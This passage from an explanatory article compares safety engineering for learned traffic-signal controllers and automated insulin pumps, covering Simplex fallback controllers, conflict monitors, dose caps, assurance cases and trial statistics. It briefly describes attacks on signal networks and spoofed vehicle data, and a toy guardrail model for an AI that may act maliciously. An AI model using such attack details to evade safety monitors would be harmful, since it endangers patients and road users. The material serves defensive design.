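One version was trained only on pattern A and the other on three patterns. On A, both cut average delay on all eight movements, by between 11.1% and 31.7%. Neither had trained on pattern D, which differed most from A. On D, the version trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight and turning left. The version trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements. On pattern E, which was much more like A, both versions did well except on westbound traffic going straight.

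According to the paper's abstract, the more broadly trained version consistently outperformed actuated control. But on pattern D, it caused slightly longer delays for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that a controller minimizing the junction's total delay may give low priority to movements with few vehicles. A few drivers can therefore wait longer even when the average delay falls.

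The test also somewhat disadvantaged the narrowly trained version, because the researchers had tuned the actuated signal it was compared against for pattern D. On a real street, traffic can change without anyone retuning the actuated signal, so its settings would then be out of date too. The researchers did not test faulty data or failed sensors, which they leave to future work.

Broader training helps only with conditions that someone thinks to include. Each version trained on 5,000 simulated hours. An event that occurs in one hour out of 10,000, or about once in 14 months of continuous operation, would have about a 60% chance of never appearing in that training, even if the simulator produced it at its real rate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Intersection Management in RITI Communities* (2024), a University of Hawaii report on rural, isolated, tribal and indigenous communities, Xiao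 warns that a learned policy would "ignore" rare events such as extreme weather. Xiao proposes making such events more common in the simulator, then correcting the calculations for their true frequency.

### Road users that detectors miss

A controller can't respond to someone its detectors miss, however well designers choose the reward. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Using Alternative Technologies to Detect Vehicles at Signalized Intersections* (2024) says that detectors embedded in the road do not always register bicycles, motorcycles or electric cars. Engineers often calibrate these detectors to the metal in an ordinary car. According to *Signal Detection and Actuation*, from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), an undetected cyclist has to wait for a car to arrive, dismount to press the pedestrian button if there is one, or cross illegally. A long wait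 can put cyclists in immediate danger if they give up and ride through the red light.

Cameras can detect bicycles, but bad weather can make them less reliable. In May 2026, Minnesota's transport department installed a video system in Northfield that detects waiting cyclists and triggers the signal. Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Updated bike detection signal system operating at Northfield intersection* (2026) says that weather, wind and visibility can affect the system's performance. Cyclists may therefore be less likely to get a green light in bad weather, when waiting is more unpleasant and drivers have more trouble seeing them.

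Automatic pedestrian detection has had very uneven results. MnDOT's *Passive Pedestrian Detection Analysis* (2024) reports that accuracy ranged from 23% to 83% across junctions in a Minneapolis test. The vendor later made updates and had the system re-evaluated, so these figures may not represent its best performance. Push buttons also miss some pedestrians, since compliance with them ranged from 55% to 82% at the study junctions. Combining a button with a camera makes sense because a person missed by one may still trigger the other.

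If an agency calculates average delay from the same detectors that missed the cyclist, the cyclist's four-minute wait counts as zero and the junction appears to be working well. The agency needs a separate measurement, such as a person counting on the street, to find the problem.

Wrong settings can make a working detector harmful. If a technician accidentally swaps the labels of the north-south and east-west detectors, the software records a north-south queue as an east-west one and lengthens the east-west green. The north-south queue then grows, so the software lengthens the east-west green even more in the next cycle. A fixed plan might give north-south too little green, but it wouldn't keep reducing it.

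### Tampering and false data

In 2014, Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a working network of nearly 100 traffic signals with the road agency's cooperation. They found that an outsider could take control of signals, largely because of basic weaknesses such as unencrypted communication and unchanged default passwords. Separate safety hardware still prevented conflicting greens, but an attacker could have disrupted traffic by changing the timing. The findings support encrypting the links, replacing default passwords, restricting who can reach the controllers and keeping the safety hardware independent of the network, whatever timing software the signals use.

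Encryption doesn't protect against false reports from a legitimate sender. In 2018, another University of Michigan team, led by Qi Alfred Chen, studied a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that used location and speed messages from connected vehicles. They found that false data from a single vehicle could make traffic 23.4% worse than it would have been without the system. The attack worked because the timing algorithm gave too much weight to one vehicle's report.

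For a designer, a false vehicle message is much like a reading from a faulty glucose sensor, except that someone chooses the error. Checking vehicle messages against roadside detectors would make false ones easier to catch, and limiting how far any one vehicle can change the timing would reduce the damage from any that go undetected. That limit could also make the signals respond too little to a real queue, because where few vehicles send data, a single accurate message may be the only sign of it.

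### Why a lack of recorded injuries proves little

None of the research described here reports an injury caused by a learned signal controller. Most of it was done in simulation, and the street trials of FuzzyLight and Traffic-R1 covered only 32 junctions in total. Serious crashes at any one junction are rare, so trials this small could easily miss a real increase in risk.

An injury caused by signal timing might also be recorded under another cause. If an undetected cyclist waits four minutes, rides through a red light and gets hit, the police report will probably blame the cyclist. If a driver hits the car in front after an unexpectedly short green, the crash will look like an ordinary rear-end collision. To connect either crash to the software, an investigator would need the log of detections and commands from the preceding minutes, and would have to work out what would have happened with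 different timing. Insulin pump recalls link reported injuries to a specific fault in a named product, but there seems to be no comparable public count for signal-timing software.

Researchers can look for dangerous behavior without waiting for crashes. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, say that systematic safety testing of AI signal controllers before deployment "remains underexplored". They built a program that searches a simulator for traffic patterns in which a controller becomes unsafe, then weights the severity of the simulated danger by how likely each pattern is, using more than 11 years of real traffic volumes. Retraining weak controllers on these patterns lowered the estimated risk, with a slight to modest loss of efficiency.

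## What stops a wrong command from taking effect?

Engineers design both kinds of system to allow for the controller sometimes being wrong. They put *interlocks*, simple mechanisms that block any forbidden command, between the controller and the actuator. A typical design has limits on each command, a separate monitor that checks what actually happens, and a *fallback mode*, simpler behavior that the system switches to when its controller can't be trusted.

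Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an insulin controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 five-minute cycles, or about every three and a half days, and an interlock misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous dose gets through about once in nine and a half years. If both layers depend on the same glucose sensor, one false reading can make both fail at once, and the second adds very little protection. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection to duplicating hardware or software, since the copies share vulnerabilities.

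### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known general design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple one that engineers have verified stands by. A decision module chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as a way to gain the complex controller's features while keeping the simple one's safety.

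*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers can verify and a fast one that they can't. The engineers let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always correct, even if a person sorts the list in place of the fast program.

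Control is harder because there is usually no quick way to check whether a dose or a green light is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still stabilize the system after the command, which is easier to determine. In a Simplex system, the decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, even if they make the system perform badly.

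Sha gives the Boeing 777 as one example. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a second, simpler controller could handle. The simpler one uses control laws originally developed for the 747. Another example is the pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. Nobody can verify how a patient will use the button, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

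### Switching before it is too late

The simple controller can help only if it takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a *recoverable* state as one from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.

For an insulin pump, the simplest backup is to stop delivery, which can't remove insulin that is already in the body. Take the person from the earlier examples, whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit, and ignore food and background insulin. Their state is recoverable if:

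glucose − 40 × insulin on board ≥ 70

At 190 mg/dL, the patient can have up to 3 units of insulin on board. Suppose they have 1.2 and the controller commands another 2.5, for a total of 3.7. Five minutes later, glucose would still be near 190, but it would be heading for 42, and stopping the pump would no longer help. A monitor that acted only when glucose reached 70 would be far too late.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the switching condition in general form. The decision module must switch if:

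Reach≤*η*(*x*, *u*) ∩ *U* ≠ ∅ or Reach=*η*(*x*, *u*) ⊄ *R*

*x* is the current state, *u* the proposed command and *η* the time until the next decision. *U* is the set of unsafe states and *R* the set of recoverable ones. The first half covers commands that could cause harm before the next decision, and the second covers commands that could leave the system beyond recovery by then. The 2.5-unit dose fails only the test in the second half.

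The paper proves that a system following this rule stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a recoverable state. Someone who injects 4 units with a pen and then turns on automation may not be starting in a recoverable state, in which case the proof doesn't cover them.

A common shortcut is to switch whenever the system gets close to the edge of the recoverable set, without examining each command. The margin has to cover the largest change possible in one cycle. If the pump allows at most 0.5 units per cycle, one command can lower the eventual glucose by 20 mg/dL, so the decision module should switch once the person's glucose is heading below 90 mg/dL.

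Designers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If it takes over again as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which can make it unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore uses a *dwell time*, a minimum period under the simple controller before the system switches back.

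*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, one crash can stop all three.

To stop a neural network's wrong commands from taking effect, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, divide one chip into two isolated parts. The network runs in one part, on an ordinary operating system that the designers treat as untrustworthy. The other part handles sensing and actuation and runs the safety monitor and the backup controller. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, but not on anything as slow and variable as the body's response to insulin.

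### Inside a signal cabinet

Suppose adaptive software requests a green for the side street four seconds into the main road's green. The request goes to the *controller unit*, the computer in the roadside cabinet that runs the signal phases. If the minimum green is eight seconds, the unit holds the main road's green for four more. It then runs the yellow and all-red from its own stored settings to clear the junction before giving the side street a green. The adaptive software can influence when the change begins, but not how long the yellow and all-red last.

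The stored yellow comes from the formula in the previous section, which is really a stopping distance turned into a time. A driver traveling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, needs this much road to stop:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

A driver any closer than that has to keep going, so the yellow should last long enough to cover the same distance at full speed. Dividing by *v* gives the formula. At 35 mph, or 51.3 feet per second, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 10 ft/s²:

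yellow time = 1 + 51.3 ÷ (2 × 10) ≈ 3.6 seconds

With a yellow of only 3 seconds, a driver between 154 and 183 feet from the intersection could neither stop comfortably nor reach it before the red. Engineers lengthen the yellow on downhill approaches, where cars take longer to stop.

Next, the controller unit operates the *load switches*, which send power to the lamps. The *conflict monitor*, a separate device in the cabinet, checks the result by measuring the voltage at the terminals where the signal wires leave the cabinet. The same measurement can catch a bad command, a failed load switch or a wiring mistake. EDI (2016), a US manufacturer, calls its newer version a malfunction management unit.

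The monitor's list of permitted combinations is on a removable card, where a technician solders a wire jumper for each pair of channels that may be green together. Software updates and network messages cannot change this wiring. A 16-channel monitor has 120 possible pairs, and it treats every pair without a jumper as a conflict. A forgotten jumper therefore shuts the junction down unnecessarily, while an extra one removes protection without any sign of it.

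The monitor waits briefly before acting on a conflict. According to EDI (2017), a monitor built to TS 1, an older National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) standard, ignores conflicts shorter than 200 milliseconds, always acts on those longer than 450, and typically acts at 350. At 35 mph, a car travels 23 feet in 450 milliseconds. The monitor is fast enough to stop most drivers from responding to a false green, but not a driver who is already moving and sees the red disappear at the last moment.

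The delay keeps a brief electrical glitch from shutting down the junction, but it can also let repeated short faults go undetected. In an example from EDI, a faulty load switch makes a green light flicker on for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds. Each pulse is too short to count as a conflict, so the basic check could miss the flickering for as long as it continues. EDI added a second check that combines repeated pulses into one event.

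The monitor also checks for a channel with no light powered, and for a yellow or all-red that is too short. These checks are less tailored to the junction than the stored settings. A monitor that accepted any yellow of at least 2.7 seconds would pass the 3-second yellow in the example. The controller unit, which the monitor supervises, can also send a message that turns off the check for unpowered lights, presumably so that the unit can flash the signals on purpose.

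When the monitor detects a lasting fault, it cuts the power to a relay, whose contacts switch the signals to flashing. This design is sensible because a monitor that loses power should also cause the signals to flash. After a conflict, the signals flash until someone resets the monitor, and a power cut doesn't clear the fault. After a drop in the cabinet's 24-volt supply, the monitor can reset itself once the voltage has returned and a minimum flashing time has passed. This minimum works like the dwell time in Simplex.

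NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2003), the TS 2 standard, also has the controller unit and the monitor check each other regularly. These checks help because an interlock that rarely acts can fail unnoticed. EDI recommends testing its monitor at least once a year, so a fault that the automatic checks miss could last for months.

### Limits on an insulin command

Whether an insulin dose is dangerous depends on the person's glucose, so a pump has no equivalent of the soldered card. Designers can still set fixed limits on each dose and on the hourly total. A maximum of 0.5 units per automatic dose would block a command for 5 units caused by a misplaced decimal point. But it would allow twelve 0.5-unit doses in an hour, so the hourly limit matters more for errors that repeat.

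A cap based on insulin on board is stricter, because it counts insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. The recoverability rule above is one version, with a cap that rises with glucose. With 1.2 units on board, it allows 1.8 more units at 190 mg/dL but only 0.3 at 130. Meals complicate this, since the 6-unit dose for 60 grams of carbohydrate would break the rule, and the pump has to rely on the user's word that food is coming.

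*Predictive suspension* stops insulin when glucose is forecast to fall below a threshold, before it gets there. Suppose a person's glucose is at 100 mg/dL and heading for 60 because they have 1 unit on board beyond their background needs. Stopping a background rate of 0.8 units an hour for one hour will eventually keep glucose 32 mg/dL higher, raising the forecast to 92. But rapid-acting insulin takes about 10 to 20 minutes to start lowering glucose and longer to reach its full effect, so withholding it makes little difference at first, and a person who is already at 65 and falling needs sugar.

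Commands sent to the pump by radio should expire, because a dose that was right when it was calculated may be wrong when it arrives. Suppose the controller calculates 0.48 units at a glucose of 190 mg/dL, but the link drops and the command arrives 40 minutes later, when glucose is down to 120. The pump should discard it. Home-built closed-loop systems have long used a form of expiry by commanding temporary background rates, which the pump itself cancels when their time is up. A serial number on each command also lets the pump recognize a repeat, so it doesn't give a second dose if the controller resends a command after a lost confirmation.

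*Authentication* uses cryptography to check that a command came from the paired controller, and would have blocked the attack on older Medtronic pumps. Combined with serial numbers, it also blocks genuine commands that an attacker has recorded and sent again. It doesn't help if the controller is faulty or someone has taken it over, because dangerous commands then carry a valid signature.

If glucose readings stop, a controller can't keep adjusting insulin for long, but it can hold the last rate for a few cycles and then return to a preset background rate. The Omnipod 5 runs its dosing algorithm on the Pod itself, so automation can continue without the phone. Losing the sensor removes the algorithm's main input, and the system has an alert for this.

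FDA's rule for these controllers sets the result makers must achieve but lets them choose the numbers. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025) for Omnipod 5 states that the maker must show that therapy stays safe when communication fails and when it returns. Tests have to cover blockages, malfunctions and commands that occur while communication is down. When communication returns, the controller has to find out what the pump delivered in the meantime, or its estimate of insulin on board will be wrong.

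Omnipod 5's public summary lists a maximum insulin delivery alert but doesn't disclose the limit or how long the system waits for a missing reading. A doctor can't tell from the summary how much insulin the pump could deliver in response to a false reading. Traffic signals are better in this respect, because anyone with a key to the signal cabinet can inspect the jumpers.

The December 2025 clearance also covered a change to an interlock. Insulet changed its Automated Delivery Restriction alert so that users can stay in automated mode after acknowledging it. The stated purpose was to improve the user experience, and it probably does, since being switched to manual mode at night is inconvenient and carries its own risks. But the alert is also one of the few signs of a leaking Pod, and users who can stay in automated mode after acknowledging it may be slower to look for a leak.

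### Neither system has a harmless off state

Traffic signals and insulin pumps both have a mild fallback and a more drastic one. If adaptive software fails, the signal's control cabinet can usually go back to a stored timing plan, and drivers may never notice. It needs to switch the signals to flashing only when the lights may be unreliable. An insulin pump can return to its preset rate or stop delivering insulin.

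| Fallback | What it relies on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stored timing plan | A plan that still suits the traffic | Delay |
| Flashing red | Drivers who stop and take turns | Crashes and long queues |
| Preset insulin rate | A rate that still suits the wearer | Low or high glucose |
| No insulin | Somebody who notices and restarts it | Ketoacidosis |

The preset insulin rate can be dangerous because it may have become outdated while it wasn't being used. Suppose a person now needs 0.8 units an hour, but last year's program still delivers 1.0. Each hour of the extra 0.2 units eventually lowers glucose by about 8 mg/dL, so an eight-hour night would take someone from 130 to 66. Automation would have corrected the mismatch every night without anyone noticing, so the old setting may not matter until the automation fails. Wearers and their doctors should review the preset rate even if the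 pump rarely uses it.

Stopping insulin is the better response to imminent hypoglycemia, which can become an emergency within minutes, because the danger of stopping builds more slowly. In a person who makes no insulin, ketones can begin to rise within a few hours of a complete interruption. Ketoacidosis may follow later that day or overnight, or sooner if the person is ill. A suspension is therefore usually safe for an hour but not for a whole night, so it needs a time limit as well as an alarm. The limit also matters when the detector is wrong, as when the Tandem Mobi falsely detected blockages.

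Flashing red has no such grace period. According to the Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual*, signals that flash because of a malfunction should flash red in every direction. Every driver must then stop, and go only when the way is clear. This is manageable at a small junction but much harder where three lanes arrive from each side. Pedestrians also lose their walk signal. Flashing yellow on the main road would reduce queues, but drivers on that road would no longer have to stop.

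It is hard to say how many crashes malfunction flashing causes, because researchers have mostly studied junctions that cities set to flash at night, when traffic is light. Those results may not apply to a busy junction that starts flashing at 5 p.m. and continues until a technician arrives. Flashing red is clearly safer than conflicting greens but probably more dangerous than a working signal, so a monitor that trips too easily can also lead to deaths.

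### Filters for learned controllers

A *safety filter* checks each command from a controller and changes it if necessary, often to the nearest command that meets the safety limits. FuzzyLight's minimum green is a very simple example. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters can chatter (switch rapidly on and off) and favors Simplex for small processors. But Simplex's switching rule is limited by how well engineers describe the states from which the simple controller can recover.

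For insulin, that description varies from person to person and from day to day. If exercise raises the effect of each unit from 40 to 70 mg/dL, the rule above still allows 3 units at 190 mg/dL. Those units would be enough to lower glucose by 210 mg/dL, more than the person has, which means a severe emergency. One response is to have the filter learn how the body behaves.

Zhou and colleagues built such a filter, KnowSafe, as a wrapper between the controller and the pump. A neural network forecasts glucose, and its training penalizes forecasts that break rules about how fast the body can change. If the forecast leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, the filter calculates how much time is left to act. It then plans how to bring glucose back to a target of 120 to 150 mg/dL and replaces the controller's commands with its own.

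In simulations with faults and attacks on the controller, KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a rules-only method and 52.7% for a data-only method. It caused no new hazards, but about one in 14 still got through. The researchers report no false negatives in predicting hazards, so the filter may have predicted at least some of the remaining hazards but been unable to prevent them. They assume that each fault is temporary and happens only once, which excludes a controller that is slightly wrong every day.

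A learned filter also loses some of the simplicity that made Simplex attractive. Like the controller, it can encounter conditions outside its training, possibly at the same time. Nesti and colleagues mention using neural networks to estimate the recoverable region, and they advise certifying the networks' behavior in some way before a safety monitor uses them.

If a filter is simple enough, formal verification can check every possible case. *Modelling a Guardrail for an AI Control System Using CSP* (Martin, 2024) does this for a toy artificial pancreas with glucose levels from 0 to 9. The AI in the model may inject or withhold insulin at random, as if it were broken or malicious. When glucose reaches 8, a simple algorithm permanently takes over and injects insulin whenever glucose is above 3. A verification program confirmed that glucose never reaches 9 in the model. Without the override,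 the program found that glucose can reach 9 if the person keeps eating and the AI keeps withholding insulin.

The proof covers only high glucose, because Martin left out hypoglycemia to keep the model simple. This omission is serious because the AI can lower glucose to zero without triggering the override, which acts only when glucose reaches 8. The person starts at level 5 with one unit of insulin. If they don't eat and the AI injects one unit at every step, glucose falls by one level each time and reaches zero after five steps. Insulin in the model also starts working at the next step. With a realistic delay, a takeover one level below the danger line could come too late. Martin acknowledges that the result depends on how realistic the patient model is.

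Martin calls the override a guardrail, a metaphor now common in discussions of AI. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a paper that examines whether the guardrail view is over-simplistic and draws on safety engineering for more specific controls, particularly for general-purpose AI. The toy pancreas supports that criticism. "Guardrail" suggests protection on both sides, but this override covers only high glucose. A description such as "switches to a fixed rule when measured glucose reaches 8" is less reassuring but more useful, because it leads readers to ask what happens when glucose is low or the measurement is wrong.

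### Hazards that an interlock can't measure

An interlock works best when engineers can specify the hazard in advance and measure it directly. Conflicting greens meet both conditions almost perfectly. The 120 pairs on the card cover every two-channel combination, and the monitor measures voltage at the last point before the wires leave the cabinet. It doesn't use traffic data, so a broken vehicle detector can't affect it. However, it doesn't measure the light itself, and it can't detect a signal head that the wind has turned toward the wrong road.

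A dose based on a false reading is much harder to block. In the earlier example, the sensor reads 190 when true glucose is 150. The controller builds up to 2 units on board, and the recoverability rule calculates 190 − 80 = 110, well above 70. The interlock therefore approves every dose, even though true glucose is heading for 70. KnowSafe has the same weakness, because Zhou and colleagues assume that its readings are sound or that a separate detector has already caught the bad ones, though they did test how the quality of that detector affects the results.

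Designers can allow for sensor error by subtracting a margin from each reading. With a margin of 40, the rule permits 2 units at a reading of 190, which still brings glucose to the target of 110 if the sensor is accurate, because the target is already 40 above the danger line. To cover an error of 80, the rule would have to stop at 1 unit, which would leave a person with an accurate sensor at 150. Protecting against larger errors therefore raises daily glucose for everyone whose sensor works.

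A second measurement would help more, but a blood glucose meter provides one only when the wearer pricks a finger. FDA's rule instead requires makers to specify how well a sensor must perform before it can supply data to a controller. That keeps out poorly designed sensors but doesn't prevent bad batches, as the Libre 3 recall showed.

In both systems, whether a simple device can block a hazard depends on whether it can measure it. The conflict monitor can't prevent a queue on a railway crossing or a four-minute wait for an undetected cyclist, because neither shows up in the voltages it checks. An insulin pump can reliably block a 5-unit command when the limit is 0.5 units, because it can count its motor's movements. Traffic signals look better protected mainly because a simple device can measure their most sudden hazard.

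A fixed cap can limit the damage even from a hazard that nobody has detected. If automatic doses can never bring insulin on board above 1.5 units, that insulin can lower this person's glucose by at most 60 mg/dL, however wrong the sensor is. A drop that large would take them from 150 to 90, but from 110 it would take them to 50, so the cap reduces the effect of the error without making it safe. The cap also slows treatment when glucose really is 300, and the controller cannot distinguish a correct reading of 300 from a false one.

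## What evidence can show that such a system is safe enough?

No test can show that an insulin controller or a traffic signal will never hurt anyone, so the evidence has to show that the remaining risk is low enough. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level is easier to agree on for an insulin pump, whose wearer can weigh the risk against the benefit, than for a junction, where pedestrians are exposed to the risk without being consulted.

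The work starts with a *hazard analysis*, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, choose safeguards, and judge the risk that remains. The FDA rule for insulin controllers, which Innolitics reproduces, requires makers to show that they have controlled every hazard and validated every control in the final design. But the list contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. An analysis of a pump could easily include the risk that it misses a real blockage but omit the risk that it detects one that isn't there, which was the fault behind the 1,248 injuries reported for the Tandem Mobi.

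### Two short assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The table sketches an assurance case for one hazard in each system. The insulin claim uses 54 mg/dL, the usual threshold for more serious hypoglycemia.

| | Insulin: the sensor reads too high overnight | Traffic: cross traffic starts while someone is in the road |
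|---|---|---|
| Claim | Automatic doses will not take a sleeping adult below 54 mg/dL | Anyone who sets off on the walk signal will reach the far curb first |
| Argument | The controller aims for 110, so a sensor that reads 40 too high leaves true glucose at about 70 | The roadside cabinet times the crossing, and the adaptive software cannot shorten it |
| Evidence | Sensor accuracy data, simulated nights with false readings, tests of the finished pump | A measured crossing length, and bench tests in which the software keeps asking for an early change |
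| Conditions of use | Target of 110, correct personal settings, sensor errors of 40 or less, no insulin from a pen | A 32-foot crossing and a walking speed of at least 3.5 feet per second |

Both claims depend heavily on the last row. If the wearer lowers the target to 100, the same sensor error leaves true glucose at 60, only 6 above the limit. With the original target, an error of 60 leaves it at 50, which is below the limit, so the claim fails. The crossing case doesn't cover people who walk at 2.5 feet per second, so an agency with a care home near the junction needs a different claim and a longer crossing time.

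### Virtual patients

Makers first test insulin controllers on simulated people. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014, *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*). In practice, the simulator replaced tests on animals.

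The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes the model as 13 differential equations, with 36 parameters that differ from patient to patient. The equations track glucose and insulin through the body. Slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the developers, show that the virtual adults need between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day, so a controller tuned to the average adult will also be tested on adults it suits badly. The simulator also models the sensor that the controller reads and the pump that it controls.

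Simulating 24 hours takes under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*. At that speed, one computer could simulate a year for all 300 patients in about two and a half days. Researchers can also simulate situations that would be unethical or impractical to test on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* mentions lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and unannounced meals.

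The simulator's history is a good reason for caution. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycemia, which makes every controller look safer than it is, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019). The 2013 version, described in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), improved the model of low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Both versions still produced the same glucose curve for a given meal at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026). *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) added changes over the day, ten years after the FDA accepted the simulator.

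The simulator also doesn't model physical activity, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes. A controller could therefore pass every test in it and still be dangerous for the runner in the earlier example. Resalat and colleagues built a separate simulator that includes exercise, based on data from 20 people.

Not everyone accepts that simulation can fully replace animal testing. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018) claims that nobody had used animal experiments to design these algorithms since 2008. But *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) describes a controller tested in rats, on the grounds that no simulation can include every disturbance. Animal tests also leave out human errors, such as miscounting carbohydrates or sleeping through an alarm, so trials in people are still needed with either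 method.

### Testing signals before they control traffic

Simulated drivers normally don't crash, because the rules that govern them keep them apart, so researchers often count near misses instead. They use *time to collision*, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car traveling at 15 meters per second is 12 meters behind one traveling at 5 meters per second, the time to collision is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 seconds. A Federal Highway Administration program that analyzes simulator output counts anything up to 1.5 seconds as a near miss, or "conflict", by default. These counts help compare two controllers on the same simulated road, but nobody can reliably convert them into a number of real crashes.

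*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the simulator to real cabinet equipment. The simulator sends detector signals to the controller unit, reads which lamps the unit has switched on, and moves the simulated cars accordingly. Engineers can unplug a network cable, freeze a detector or have the adaptive software request an early change a thousand times, then check what reaches the lamp terminals. For the crossing claim in the table, this is better evidence than a pure simulation because it tests the equipment that will stand at the roadside. However, the controller unit runs in real time, so one test bench can cover only 168 hours of traffic a week.

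In *shadow mode*, the new controller receives live data from the street and records what it would have done, while the old controller keeps running the signals. If the new controller makes a decision every 20 seconds, it makes 4,320 a day, so within a few weeks engineers have a large sample of its responses to rain, roadworks and broken detectors. They can check the records for forbidden requests, rapid switching or a side street that never gets a green light.

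Shadow mode gives much weaker evidence about delay. Suppose the new controller would have ended a green after 20 seconds, but the old one held it for 35. The detectors record the queues that follow the 35-second green, so engineers never see what queues the shorter one would have produced. Replaying old glucose data through insulin software has the same problem. A replay can show that two controllers would have given different doses at 2 a.m., but the glucose recorded at 4 a.m. reflects only the dose the person received.

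### The Control-IQ trial

The best-known evidence from people is a trial of Tandem's Control-IQ. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US university centers to either Control-IQ or an insulin pump and glucose monitor without closed-loop control. All 168 completed the trial.

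| | Control-IQ (112 people) | Pump and monitor (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range before the trial | 61% | 59% |
| Time in range during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL during the trial | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |
| Other reported high-glucose or ketone events | 13 | 2 |
| All reported adverse events | 17 | 2 |

Control-IQ added 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14) to the time patients spent in the target glucose range, or 2.6 hours a day, after adjustment for differences between the groups. This is strong evidence that it improves glucose control. The comparison group had the same kind of sensor data and regular contact with the researchers, but its time in range didn't improve, so extra attention probably explains little of the gain.

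The adverse events are harder to interpret. The Control-IQ group had about four times as many per person as the other group. Investigators attributed nearly all of the high-glucose and ketone events, including the one case of ketoacidosis, to failed infusion sets. Brown and colleagues suspect that reporting rules caused the imbalance, because the Control-IQ pump was an investigational device and more of its problems had to be reported. The ketone readings support this explanation, since high ketones appeared about half as often in the Control-IQ group (14 of 20,571 days) as in the other group (15 of 10,285 days).

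The participants also had more experience with diabetes devices than people with type 1 diabetes generally do. Before the trial, 79% used a pump and 70% a glucose monitor. Results were similar in participants without that experience, but those participants were a minority in a small trial.

### What zero events can rule out

The researchers calculated that 123 people would be enough to detect a 7.5-point difference in time in range. They enrolled 168 to assess safety more fully, but a study of that size still reveals little about rare harms.

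Nobody in the Control-IQ group had severe hypoglycemia, meaning an episode that altered the person's consciousness and required someone else's help. Following 112 people for half a year gives 56 patient-years, and the trial's own count of 20,571 days comes to almost the same. If severe hypoglycemia occurs at a constant rate *r* per patient-year and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in *T* patient-years is:

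*P*(no events) = *e*^(−*rT*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which happens when *rT* is about 3:

*r* = 3 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 per 100 patient-years

So the trial is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to one severe episode per 19 people each year. Six of the 112 people had had severe hypoglycemia in the year before the trial, or 5.4 per 100, the same as that upper limit. The absence of events therefore only just rules out the possibility that Control-IQ left their risk unchanged. The comparison group also had no episodes, in 28 patient-years, so the trial can't show which treatment is safer in this respect. For ketoacidosis, with one case, the upper bound is 4.7 ÷ 56, or about 8.5 per 100 patient-years.

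Lower rates need far more people:

| Rate to rule out | Patient-years with no events | People followed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 per 100 patient-years | 56 | 112 |
| 1 per 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

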